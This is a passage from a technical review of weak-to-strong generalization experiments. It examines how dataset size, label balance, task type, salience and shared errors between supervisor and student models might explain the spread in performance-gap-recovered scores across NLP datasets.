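In a second experiment, Oh and colleagues used altered images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard to see, added noise around every digit, and joined pairs of digits that were both odd or both even. The task was to classify each pair as odd or even. They trained the supervisor on 500 images and averaged five runs for each number of weak labels. The gains and standard errors below are calculated from their averages and standard deviations.

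| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student | Absolute gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 (1.8) points |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 (0.6) points |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 (1.4) points |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 (1.2) points |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 (0.8) points |

The averages rise and then fall, as the theory predicts, but only the gain at 1,000 labels is clearly different from zero. The drop from 1,000 to 2,500 labels is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so it could easily be noise.

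Neither experiment closely resembles NLP fine-tuning. The students started without pretraining and made hundreds or thousands of passes over their data, whereas a language model is typically fine-tuned for two or three. The results are good evidence that a larger dataset can raise or lower the gain, but they don't show where an NLP dataset would fall on the curve.

### How many weak labels each student gets

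The published size of a dataset is a poor guide to the number of weak labels. Most multiple-choice questions become two items each, and half of all items go to the student, so the student gets about as many items as there are questions. SciQ's 11,700 training questions should produce about 23,400 items, which closely matches the roughly 23,000 that Burns and colleagues divided between supervisor and student in their linear-probe experiment.

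Datasets that were originally yes/no or three-way tasks shrink instead, because halving and balancing both remove items from the student's share. The table applies these rules to the official training sets. The last column is an estimate that doesn't subtract any items set aside for validation.

| Dataset | Official training examples | Weak labels for the student |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,600 | 2,500 |
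| WiC | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| QuaRTz | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| BoolQ | 9,400 | 3,600 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DREAM | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| QuAIL | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| SciQ | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| ANLI (round 2) | 45,500 | 14,400 |
| PIQA | 16,100 | 16,100 |
| PAWS | 49,400 | 21,800 |
| CosmosQA | 25,300 | 25,300 |
| SST-2 | 67,300 | 29,800 |
| Social IQa | 33,400 | 33,400 |
| HellaSwag | 39,900 | 39,900 |

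The other seven datasets are harder to convert. The four ETHICS datasets have between 13,700 and 28,200 training examples, and MultiRC has 5,100 questions with varying numbers of right answers. MCTACO has no official training set, so anyone replicating the work has to make one. The Twitter corpus has about 1.6 million tweets, far more than any of the others.

ANLI has almost four times as many training examples as SciQ but only about 25% more weak labels, so the sizes reported in the dataset papers are the wrong numbers to correlate with PGR.

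*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses at most 10,000 weak labels per dataset. Applied to the table, that cap would give nine of the fifteen datasets the same number of weak labels, leaving little variation in size to explain the differences in gains. For a replication such as EleutherAI's, it is safest to count the items in the splits that the code produces.

PGR doesn't consistently rise or fall with size across the three named datasets with comparable results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, CosmosQA reaches the size cap. SciQ has between 5,800 and 10,000 items, depending on whether the code makes one or two from each question, and BoolQ has at most 4,700. With GPT-2 as supervisor, SciQ had the highest PGR and BoolQ the lowest. BoolQ's small size might contribute to its low PGR, but size can't explain why SciQ has a higher PGR than CosmosQA.

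Pythia students mostly failed to beat their supervisors on QuaRTz, one of the smallest datasets, which is consistent with a student needing some minimum number of labels. But EleutherAI's student did gain on QuaRTz, so any such minimum also depends on the models or the training method.

Dataset size also determines how much the student trains. With two passes over the data and batches of 32, the student gets about 160 updates on CoLA and 2,500 on HellaSwag. A student on a small dataset could gain little because its new output layer has barely started to learn. The ceiling model would have the same problem if it trained on equally few items, so too little training could either raise or lower PGR.

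### Varying the size of one dataset

Dong and colleagues varied the number of true labels and the number of weak labels separately within one NLP dataset, SST-2. The usual half-and-half split doesn't allow this. They divided the dataset into 63,000 training and 4,349 test sentences, fine-tuned all the weights of four small BERT models as supervisors, and used Electra as the student.

They chart PGR against both numbers but draw no written conclusions about either from this experiment. They report that PGR was higher when the overlap between the two models was small relative to the supervisor's intrinsic dimension. It was also higher when they randomly flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the true labels, as they would expect if a student gains by averaging out noise. The students trained with a version of the confidence loss, so even a clear trend with size might not apply to ordinary fine-tuning on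 weak labels.

A more direct test would use ordinary fine-tuning on several datasets with plenty of data, such as HellaSwag, CosmosQA and SST-2. For each one:

1. Train one supervisor on a fixed set of true labels and use it to label 20,000 other items.
2. Train students on random subsets of 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 of these items.
3. Score every student on the same test set, against the same supervisor and the same ceiling.
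4. Repeat all of this with the same number of training updates for every subset, to separate the effect of more labels from that of more training.
5. Repeat it with new seeds and new supervisors.

The ceiling should stay fixed in step 3, because otherwise PGR could change even if the student didn't. If each PGR has a standard error of 0.05, a difference of 0.15 between two subset sizes would be about two standard errors of the difference. An experiment on three datasets could then detect an effect that a correlation across 21 datasets would probably miss. The researcher could also vary the number of true labels while keeping the number of weak labels fixed, but would then need to calculate PGR separately for each supervisor.

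Burns and colleagues also tried training students on only the 5 to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached 70 to 80%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the remaining labels were also more accurate.

### What the 55% rule leaves

The balance of true labels can explain very little of the spread in OpenAI's results, because Burns and colleagues removed nearly all of the variation in it. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped items from that class until the two classes were equal. Every training set therefore has between 45% and 55% positive items, and every test set has exactly 50%.

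The balancing rule does reduce dataset size. About 70% of CoLA's training sentences are grammatical, so balancing removes around 40% of the dataset. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so balancing removes about a quarter of its questions. A replication that skips this step would use larger, less balanced versions of CoLA and BoolQ than OpenAI's study did. If its results differed, it would be hard to tell whether size or balance was the cause.

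### Skew in the weak labels

Weak labels can be unbalanced even when the true labels are balanced, because a supervisor can mislabel one class more often than the other. The three invented supervisors below all have 70% accuracy on a balanced dataset.

| Supervisor | Positives it labels "yes" | Negatives it labels "yes" | Share of "yes" labels | Best accuracy for a student with the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
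| Even errors | 70% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Too many "yes" labels | 90% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| All errors on negatives | 100% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The last column assumes that the student ranks every positive item above every negative one but answers "yes" as often as its supervisor. In the second row, it answers "yes" to 70% of the test set, made up of all the positives (50% of the test set) and some negatives (20%), so its accuracy is 80%. In the third row, even a perfect ranking produces no gain. In general, the student's accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the distance between its share of "yes" answers and 50%, a limit that ROC AUC would not show.

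The supervisor's accuracy limits how skewed its labels can be. At 70% accuracy, the share of "yes" labels can be from 20% to 80%, but at 95% it must be between 45% and 55%. Skew is therefore mainly a concern for datasets where the supervisor is weak. Those datasets also tend to have the widest gaps, so a correlation between skew and PGR could partly reflect the supervisor's accuracy.

Soft labels reduce the risk that the student learns to answer "yes" too often. Suppose the supervisor in the second row is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. When it says "yes", the answer is "yes" 64% of the time, so its average probability of "yes" for these items is 0.64. For the items it labels "no", the average is 0.17. Over the whole dataset the average is exactly 0.50, although 70% of the probabilities are above 0.5. Training on these probabilities therefore doesn't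 push the student to answer "yes" too often overall, as training on hard labels would.

Burns and colleagues used soft labels and found them typically well calibrated, so skew is probably not a major cause of the spread in their study. It could matter more in experiments where the labels are hard or the supervisor labels data from a different source.

Researchers can check a dataset for skew by comparing three numbers on the student's training items: the share of true "yes" labels, the share of weak labels above 0.5, and the average weak probability. They can then measure the student's share of "yes" answers on the test set. If the test set is balanced and this share is far from 50%, they can move the cut-off to the student's median score and recalculate accuracy. A large improvement means the student learned more about the task than its original accuracy suggests.

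### Balance and the confidence loss

The confidence loss makes a stronger assumption about label balance. To build the training target, Burns and colleagues round the student's own predictions, choosing the cut-off for each batch so that exactly half of the items become "yes".

If a student ranks all 32 items in a batch perfectly and exactly 16 are positive, all of its rounded predictions are right. Random batches are rarely split so evenly, even in a balanced dataset, and on average about 2 of the 32 predictions (7%) are wrong. If 70% of the data is positive, an average batch has about 22 positive items. The cut-off labels about 6 of them negative, so 20% of the targets from a perfect ranking are wrong.

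Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that for unbalanced data, the cut-off should be based on the share of positive items in the weak model's predictions. A skewed supervisor would then skew the rounded predictions too. Burns and colleagues also report that forcing an even split made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but significantly improved results in a few settings. They don't identify those settings, so it isn't clear whether the datasets that benefited had skewed weak labels.

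They also tried simpler confidence losses, which reward the student for any probability far from 0.5. These gave poor results when the training data was highly unbalanced or when they left out the balancing step. A likely reason is that a student can minimize such a loss by confidently giving the same answer to every example, and unbalanced labels make that solution easy to find.

EleutherAI trains with a version of the confidence loss by default, so its results could depend on the cut-off too. It scores with ROC AUC, which keeps an unbalanced test set from distorting the scores, but unbalanced training data can still affect the student.

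### BoolQ's majority of "yes" answers

Imbalance could help explain BoolQ's unusually low PGR. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2, which supplied the weak labels, scored about 65% on both BoolQ and SciQ. But if the experiment kept BoolQ's natural proportions, a model that always answered "yes" would score about 62% on it. GPT-2 would then be only 3 points better than a constant answer on BoolQ, compared with almost 15 points on SciQ.

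In that case, most of the weak labels on BoolQ could be "yes" and say little about which questions should be answered "no". Even a capable student would learn almost nothing from them, so its gain of 1.0 point would be unsurprising. The results with the larger supervisor fit this explanation. Qwen-1.8B scored well above 62% on BoolQ, and its student had a higher PGR.

If the experiment balanced BoolQ's labels, the explanation fails, because GPT-2 would then score about as far above chance on BoolQ as on SciQ. Anyone with the weak labels could settle this by counting how many are "yes". Rerunning the experiment on BoolQ with equal numbers of yes and no questions would show how much of its difference from SciQ remains.

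## Whether task type explains the spread

BoolQ tests reading comprehension, while SciQ without its supporting paragraphs tests scientific knowledge. Unbalanced labels may account for part of the difference between their PGRs, but the rest could come from the type of task. If so, datasets of the same type should have similar gains, and a researcher could use the SciQ result to predict the result on a new science dataset.

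The published numbers slightly support the idea that task type explains the spread, but they can't settle the question because BoolQ and CosmosQA are the only two datasets of the same type with printed figures from the same pair of models.

### Named results by type

The table groups PGRs from open-model studies by task type. It includes two new results on SciQ from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), which took its training settings from OpenAI's public code.

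| Type | Dataset | Supervisor → student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | SciQ | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | 0.46 |
| | SciQ | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 0.45 and 0.49 (two studies) |
| | SciQ | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-7B | 0.56 |
| | QuaRTz | Five Pythia models → Pythia-2.8B | −0.41 to 0.03 |
| Exam questions | MMLU | Three pairs | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| Reading comprehension | CosmosQA | GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 0.21 with both |
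| | BoolQ | GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 0.04 and 0.18 |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | Same three pairs as MMLU | −0.17 to 0.40 |
| Ethics | ETHICS-cm | Same three pairs as MMLU | −2.44 to −0.52 |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | Llama 1B → 8B, Qwen 0.5B → 7B | 0.31 and 0.53 |

Inference, paraphrase, grammar and word sense have no rows. EleutherAI ran datasets of all four types but published the results only as charts.

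The reading comprehension results only weakly support an effect of task type. With GPT-2 as supervisor, CosmosQA and BoolQ differ by 0.17 and average 0.33 below SciQ. With Qwen-1.8B, they differ by only 0.03 and average about 0.25 below SciQ. The support is weak because, among any three datasets, two are usually closer to each other than to the third, and the third would be SciQ one time in three by chance.

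The pattern also depends on the training method. With the confidence loss and GPT-2 as supervisor, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports PGRs of 0.61 on SciQ, 0.27 on CosmosQA and −0.11 on BoolQ. CosmosQA's PGR is closer to SciQ's than to that of BoolQ, the other reading task.

The science group looks even less uniform, since SciQ's PGRs are all around 0.5 and QuaRTz's are mostly negative. But no study reports PGRs for both datasets with the same models, so the Pythia models could explain the difference.

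The narrower category of factual knowledge tests fits the results better. SciQ and MMLU both belong to it, and each has the highest PGR in its own study, SciQ among three datasets and MMLU among four. If the rankings were random, this would happen one time in twelve, which is weak evidence for a category that nobody proposed before seeing the results.

The large number of task types limits how much more datasets would help. Without the four that EleutherAI excluded, OpenAI's list has 18 datasets in nine groups, five of which contain a single dataset. Even if type had no effect, differences between the group averages would account for 8/17 of the variance in PGR, or 47%, on average. They would have to account for about 74% to be significant at the 5% level. Merging the nine groups into three broad ones would lower these figures to 12% and 33%. One reasonable division is by whether the answer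 is in the text, depends on outside knowledge, or is a judgement of tone or morality. The researcher should choose the division before looking at the gains.

### Difficulty, format, length and label noise

Datasets of different types also differ in other ways that could affect the gain.

Difficulty is the most obvious difference between the datasets. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, both the weak and the strong models scored lower on CosmosQA than on SciQ, with a larger drop for the weak models. But difficulty depends on the model. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 did no worse on CosmosQA than on SciQ, while the Qwen-14B ceiling was almost 4 points lower on CosmosQA. Ranking datasets by difficulty therefore requires at least the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling for each.

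Difficulty can also vary within a dataset. Agrawal and colleagues kept the task type the same but split SciQ's training questions into easy and hard ones rather than randomly. Their students remained far below the ceiling, and for some pairs of models, making the supervisors more accurate did not improve the students at all.

Item format is closely tied to task type. SciQ and CosmosQA began as multiple-choice tests, so for each item the model judges whether a proposed answer is right. BoolQ's questions were yes/no from the start, and it is the only one of OpenAI's five reading datasets without candidate answers. Its low PGR could reflect this difference in format rather than anything about reading.

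Rescoring the existing models would test the effect of the yes/no conversion without new training. A model would count as correct on a multiple-choice question if it gives the right answer a higher probability of "yes" than the wrong one. If PGR changes a lot under this scoring, the conversion is part of the explanation.

Reading tasks also have longer inputs. A small supervisor might ignore the passage and answer from the question alone, and its mistakes would then follow a pattern that the student could learn. A researcher can check this by testing the supervisor without the passages, since its accuracy will barely fall if it wasn't using them.

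Label noise is less of a concern than it seems, at least in the test set. Suppose that a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy *a* then has a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *a*

Subtracting two such scores cancels the first *e*, so the gain and the performance gap are both multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and PGR stays the same. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a 10-point gain on a 20-point gap becomes an 8-point gain on a 16-point gap. The smaller gap makes PGR noisier but doesn't bias it. Errors that the models share with the annotators can still distort PGR, as can errors in the training labels.

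### SciQ with and without its passage

EleutherAI's two versions of SciQ come closest to a controlled comparison of task types. Adding the supporting paragraph changes the task type, but the questions, candidate answers, labels, number of items and yes/no format stay the same. The only other differences are difficulty and text length.

PGR was positive on both versions, and neither was saturated. EleutherAI plots the two results but doesn't give the numbers or comment on the difference, so the comparison doesn't yet show whether the passage raises or lowers PGR.

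All three models scored above 0.999 on OpenBookQA, but at least one scored below 0.999 on SciQ, which should be one of the easiest datasets in the collection when its paragraphs are included. This makes a formatting leak in OpenBookQA more plausible.

Other researchers could repeat the comparison with EleutherAI's code and add a third version:

| Version | Text before the question | Difference from the version above |
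|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | |
| 2 | The paragraph from another question | Longer text, no help with the answer |
| 3 | The question's own paragraph | Same length, answer now in the text |

If PGR changes between versions 1 and 2, text length or distraction matters. A change between versions 2 and 3 would come from having the answer in the text, which affects both the type of task and its difficulty. To separate these effects, the researcher could use a weaker supervisor for version 3, one that is as accurate there as the original supervisor is on version 2. All three versions should include only questions that have a paragraph. Because the versions share the same questions, a paired bootstrap can estimate the differences in PGR more precisely than a comparison of unrelated datasets.

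### The salience hypothesis

The main reason to expect task type to matter is that pretraining may prepare a model for some tasks better than others. Burns and colleagues call a task *salient* if the strong model already represents it clearly. Weak labels are enough to identify a salient task, but the model has to learn a poorly represented task from the labels, including their errors.

EleutherAI compares this to Bayesian reasoning. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the true one, because the supervisor produced them. The student can still settle on the true rule if it starts out strongly biased towards it. In simplified form, after *N* labels,

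log odds of the true rule = log prior odds − *N* × *c*

where *c* is how much worse the true rule fits an average weak label than the supervisor's rule does. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 and *c* is 0.01, the supervisor's rule overtakes the true one after about 690 labels. Fine-tuning doesn't literally work like this, but the formula separates two ways in which tasks can differ. Salience determines the prior odds, while *c* depends on the supervisor's mistakes.

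The hypothesis is only useful if salience can be measured without looking at the gain. Otherwise, any low PGR can be explained after the fact by saying the task wasn't salient. Burns and colleagues tried two measures in 2023, prompting and linear probes, but listed a good definition of salience as an open problem.

For the prompting test, Burns and colleagues described each task to the model in a sentence or two and asked it to respond with 1 or 0. They used seven datasets: CosmosQA, QuAIL, SciQ, Social IQa, and the Justice, Deontology and Virtue parts of ETHICS. The prompts included either no solved examples or five, and they compared the resulting accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on true labels. Prompting worked poorly at most model sizes. But for the largest models, prompts with five examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so it took very little to elicit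 these models' abilities.

They then repeated the test with the weak supervisor's labels on the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, but the largest students still did at least as well as those fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better than either.

These results fit the salience hypothesis but don't show whether it explains the differences between datasets, because Burns and colleagues averaged over all seven datasets. The seven also include no sentiment, inference, paraphrase or grammar tasks. A direct test would compare each dataset's prompting accuracy with its PGR.

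High prompting accuracy may also come from exposure to similar questions during pretraining. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, and they suspect that such exposure helps prompting more than fine-tuning. Exposure could also contribute to SciQ's high PGRs in open models, since the dataset dates from 2017. Testing with science questions written after a student's pretraining would show how much of the gain depends on exposure.

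The other measure of salience was how well a linear probe can read the answer from the model's final activations. On average over a subset of the NLP datasets, probes trained on true labels scored 72%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning, so the activations didn't represent most of the tasks fully linearly. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on true labels raised the probe's score to 78%, closing 60% of the difference despite the errors in the weak labels. Fine-tuning can therefore change a task's salience, so any comparison of datasets should measure salience beforehand.

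EleutherAI trained two probes on weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. One was a logistic regression, and the other averaged the labels of the 50 most similar training items. Both did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets but occasionally beat it. This is some evidence that pretrained activations represent some datasets much more clearly than others, though EleutherAI doesn't relate the pattern to task type.

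### What pretraining contributes

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which the true task corresponds to a direction in a high-dimensional space and pretraining gives the student a starting direction. Their *alignment* ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the theory, a student with a random starting direction learns almost nothing, even from true labels. If the starting direction is close enough to the true one, training on weak labels moves the student closer until the supervisor's systematic errors stop progress.

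In the simulations, the student outperformed its supervisor only if its starting alignment was above a critical value. A student that started at 0.1 never outperformed its supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or higher quickly did. With much longer training, those students' performance slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level.

If real tasks behave the same way, a dataset could show a clear gain or none, depending on which side of the threshold its alignment falls. But the theory doesn't predict the threshold well. It guarantees success only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, depending on the network's activation function, whereas students in the simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

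Yao and colleagues also tested real language models at different stages of pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters. The tasks were two preference datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Accuracy then improved with further pretraining and eventually levelled off. On the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear probe explained about 90% of the variance in the Pythia students' performance.

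That figure is less impressive than it looks because each student Yao and colleagues tested was a linear classifier, trained on weak labels on top of a frozen model. Activations that separate the classes better should help any linear classifier, wherever its labels come from. The result is also for accuracy, so it doesn't show that PGR rises in the same way.

The experiment compares different versions of a model on the same task. To explain the spread between datasets, researchers would need to compare different tasks on the same model. They could train a probe on true labels for each dataset and divide the probe's lead over chance by the ceiling's lead over chance. For the averages in Burns and colleagues' probe experiment, this ratio is 22/32, or 69%. If salience explains the spread, datasets with a higher ratio should have higher PGRs.

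*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the strong model as a network that already has a separate group of neurons for each task. Training on weak labels for one task then mainly adjusts that task's group. Because the theory assumes these separate groups, it describes how salience could work but isn't evidence that any particular task is salient in a real model.

The most direct evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who added a round of language-model training on the text of ChatGPT's preference data to try to make the task more salient. The extra training raised PGR. No one has published the same experiment across named NLP datasets of several types.

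### Gains on easier tasks

A competing view is that gains are largest when both the supervisor and the student can represent the task. Dong argues in *Understanding Post-training through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* that on easy tasks both models have little bias, the error that would remain even with unlimited true labels. Most of the supervisor's error is then variance, which the student can average out.

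Dong cites OpenAI's study for the claim that gains are larger on easier tasks. That study found larger gains on NLP tasks than on chess puzzles or ChatGPT's preference data, but it didn't rank the 22 NLP datasets by difficulty. The three settings also differ in format and training, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that difficulty explains the differences between NLP datasets.

For tasks that the student knows well and the supervisor doesn't, salience predicts a large gain, while Dong's account predicts a small one because the supervisor's errors are mostly bias. SciQ with GPT-2 as supervisor is probably such a case, and the student still recovers almost half of the gap. PGR on SciQ is nearly the same when the supervisor is Qwen-1.8B, which is much more accurate. Both results favour salience. BoolQ supports Dong's account more than SciQ does, because PGR on BoolQ is higher with the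 better supervisor.

A researcher can find out which kind of error dominates on a dataset by training the supervisor on increasing numbers of true labels. Much of the error is variance if the supervisor's accuracy keeps rising, while most of the remaining error is bias if accuracy levels off far below the ceiling. Grouping datasets by their dominant kind of error would make comparisons of PGR more informative than sorting them into "easy" and "hard".

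### Several capabilities in one student

The studies above train a separate student on each dataset. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) also trained single students on eight datasets at once. Three of these, SciQ, OpenBookQA and MCTACO, are among OpenAI's 22. The others test mathematics (GSM8K), planning (SCAN), fact-checking (CREAK), commonsense (ECQA) and inference (e-SNLI). The models were versions of Qwen1.5, mostly with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

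On average, students trained on all eight datasets performed about as well as students trained on a single dataset, and both beat their supervisors. Zhou and colleagues then used worse labels from a smaller supervisor, for GSM8K in one experiment and for both ECQA and e-SNLI in another. Performance on the remaining datasets hardly changed. Removing the same datasets altogether also had little effect on the others.

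Zhou and colleagues conclude that the capabilities generalize largely independently, which fits the idea that separate groups of neurons handle separate tasks. Their conclusion also suggests that a student's gain on one dataset depends mainly on that dataset's own weak labels. If so, bad labels on one dataset are unlikely to reduce gains on the others when a student is trained on many datasets together.

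Task type could still matter even if training on one dataset doesn't affect another. Two science datasets could have similar PGRs because the student learned a lot of science in pretraining. The averages could also hide effects within a type. Worse labels for ECQA might harm CREAK, which also involves common sense, without visibly lowering an average that includes mathematics and planning. A better test would weaken the labels for one commonsense dataset and compare the change on other commonsense datasets with the change on unrelated ones.

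## Whether the two models' errors explain the spread

Size, label balance and task type are properties of the dataset alone, so they can't explain why the gain on one dataset changes with the models. On QuaRTz, most of the Pythia students scored below their supervisors, while EleutherAI's Llama 3 8B student scored above its Qwen supervisor. Three other explanations depend on both the dataset and the pair of models: how often the two models make the same errors before training, how many examples can teach the student something the supervisor hasn't learned, and how far the trained student's predictions differ from its weak labels.

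### CAPA, a measure of shared errors

Two models with 50% accuracy could be wrong on the same half of a test set or on opposite halves. Goel and colleagues expect a student to gain more in the second case, because its supervisor is then right on the examples the student gets wrong.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, since it rises with accuracy. On a yes/no task, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of items, while two with 50% accuracy agree on only half. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. They call the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

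CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the two models give to the right answer of an item, and *ā* and *b̄* the averages of these probabilities over all items. For yes/no items,

observed agreement = average of [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

chance agreement = *āb̄* + (1 − *ā*)(1 − *b̄*)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models would. When CAPA is positive, their errors tend to fall on the same items, and when it is negative, on different ones. The example below compares a supervisor with two possible students on two items. Each number is the probability that a model assigns to the right answer.

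| | Supervisor | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Item 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

All three models get one of the two items right and give the correct answer an average probability of 0.6, so chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for either pair. Student A's observed agreement with the supervisor is (0.74 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.64, which gives a CAPA of 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. Student B's observed agreement is (0.42 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.40, which gives a CAPA of −0.25. If the hypothesis is right, student B has more to gain from this supervisor.

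On yes/no tasks, the numerator is twice the covariance between *a* and *b*, so CAPA is high when the same items are easy for both models. A student that can't do a task at all, and gives every item a probability of about 0.5, therefore has a CAPA close to 0 with any supervisor.

Goel and colleagues found that the models' probabilities add little on these datasets. Error consistency, a simpler measure that uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, showed nearly the same relation to the gain. A researcher who saved only the models' answers can use it instead.

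### The 180-run study

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors with three students and ran all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's datasets. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the students (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) had 7 to 9 billion. They took the training code and most settings, including the small added weights and the confidence loss, from EleutherAI. They measured CAPA on validation items before the student saw any weak labels, and the gain on separate test items after it had trained on them.

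Across the 180 runs, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and it was negative for every pair of models. Taken at face value, similarity accounts for 72% of the variance in gain, far more than anyone has shown for another property. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the partial correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for 12% of the remaining variance.

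The drop is so large because of how the study defines gain. Goel and colleagues subtract the student's own accuracy before weak-to-strong training, when only its output layer is trained, instead of the supervisor's accuracy. Their gain therefore includes the points that the student needs just to catch up with its supervisor. Two invented datasets show how much this matters:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
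|---|---|---|
| Student before training on weak labels | 60% | 80% |
| Supervisor | 75% | 82% |
| Student after training | 75% | 86% |
| Ceiling | 85% | 90% |
| Gain from the student's starting point | 15 points | 6 points |
| Gain over the supervisor | 0 points | 4 points |
| PGR | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest possible similarity | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The last row uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models whose accuracies differ by 15 points must disagree on at least 15% of items, which limits how similar they can be. A student that starts far behind its supervisor has a lower maximum similarity and more room to improve. This produces a negative correlation between similarity and gain even if shared errors have no effect on what the student learns. In the table, the dataset with the lower limit has the larger gain by this definition and a PGR of 0.

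The study's averages suggest that catching up makes up more than half of the gain. The students started at 75.1%. Their supervisors scored 4.1 points higher, the trained students 7.4 points higher and the ceilings 11.2 points higher. This gives a PGR of

(7.4 − 4.1) / (11.2 − 4.1) = 3.3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.46

which is the mean gain divided by the mean gap.

For the spread in PGR or absolute gain, −0.35 is the more relevant figure. The gain from the student's starting accuracy is the supervisor's initial lead over the student plus the student's final lead over the supervisor. Controlling for the supervisor's initial lead removes the first part, so the partial correlation is the same whether the gain is measured from the student's starting accuracy or from the supervisor's accuracy, provided all accuracies are measured on the same test items.

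The remaining correlation of −0.35 controls for the supervisor's lead but not for the level of accuracy. A student at 60% with a supervisor at 65% has much more room to improve than a student at 90% with a supervisor at 95%, although the lead is 5 points in both cases. If low accuracy also goes with low similarity, room to improve could explain some of the remaining correlation.

The other doubt is how many of the results are independent. Goel and colleagues report p < 0.01, which would be right for 180 independent runs. But they also report that CAPA depends mostly on the dataset and varies little between pairs of models, so the study is closer to 15 observations, one per dataset, than to 180. With 15 observations and one control, a partial correlation must exceed 0.53 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The result could still hold, because averaging the 12 pairs on each dataset might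 strengthen the correlation by removing noise. The raw correlation of −0.85 would be significant with 15 observations, but the definition of gain inflates it.

The choice of runs also limits the result. Goel and colleagues dropped three other supervisors because training on their labels made some students worse. They also left out HellaSwag, on which both the weak and strong models often scored below 60%. The correlation therefore describes supervisors that are more accurate than the student is before training. It might not help predict the failures, which most need explaining.

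In the appendix, Goel and colleagues chart accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the 12 pairs. The order is the same on all 15 datasets, with the starting student lowest, then the supervisor, the trained student and the ceiling. On average, the trained student therefore beat its supervisor even on BoolQ and QuaRTz, the two datasets with the weakest results in other studies. The charts have no accompanying table of values, so they don't provide PGRs for named datasets.

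The 180 runs already contain the data for a stricter test. For each dataset, a researcher could average PGR over the 12 pairs and correlate it with average similarity, controlling for starting accuracy and the ceiling. A separate test within datasets would compare each pair's similarity and gain with that dataset's averages. If shared errors matter, less similar pairs should gain more on the same data. This second test would rule out explanations that involve only the dataset, but it would be weak because similarity varies little between pairs.

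### Whether the student learns from its supervisor's knowledge

Goel and colleagues also tested the mechanism behind their hypothesis. If a student gains from a supervisor that has learned different things, it should correctly answer some items that the supervisor gets right and the ceiling model gets wrong. They trained the ceiling model on the same true labels as the supervisor and divided the test items by which of the two was right. The table shows the student's accuracy on each part, with the part's size, calculated from the study's average accuracies, in brackets.

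| | Ceiling right | Ceiling wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97% (76% of items) | 42.2% (3% of items) |
| Supervisor wrong | 71.9% (10% of items) | 12% (11% of items) |

They attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, meaning that the weak labels bring out what the student already knew, and the 42.2% to knowledge passed from the supervisor to the student. As a baseline, they note that about 10% of predictions change when a model trains on the other half of the data, which could account for the 12% on items that both models get wrong.

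However, a baseline of 10% is too low for the 42.2%. When the supervisor and the ceiling disagree on a yes/no item, one of them must be right, and the student must agree with one of them. A student that agreed with the ceiling in 72% of all disagreements, regardless of which model was right, would score 72% on the items that only the ceiling gets right and 28% on those that only the supervisor gets right. The real student scored 14 points above that 28%.

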